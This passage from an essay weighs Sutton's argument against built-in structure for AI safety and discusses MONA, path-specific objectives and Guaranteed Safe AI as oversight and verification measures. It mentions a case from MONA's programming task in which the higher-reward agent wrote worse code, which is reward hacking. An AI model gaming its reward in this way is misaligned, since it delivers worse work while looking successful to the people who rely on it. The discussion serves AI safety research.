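Defenders of structure can reply that its aim is assurance, not performance, as with the bank that has to show which facts influenced a loan decision. Higher measured performance may also be misleading, as in MONA's programming task, where the agent with the higher reward wrote the worse code. But this defence applies only to structure that provides assurance. A module that is only called "goals" guarantees nothing, and if it affects performance, it lowers it.

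Sutton's argument is also weaker against structure placed around a learner than against structure inside it. MONA and path-specific objectives work with ordinary networks and training methods. Guaranteed Safe AI allows any system at its core, and a better learner could help build the world model and find the proofs. The remaining drawback is that a cautious overseer or verifier will block some useful actions. Where the risks are high enough, Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers, like aircraft makers, to accept this drawback and demonstrate that a system is safe before deploying it.
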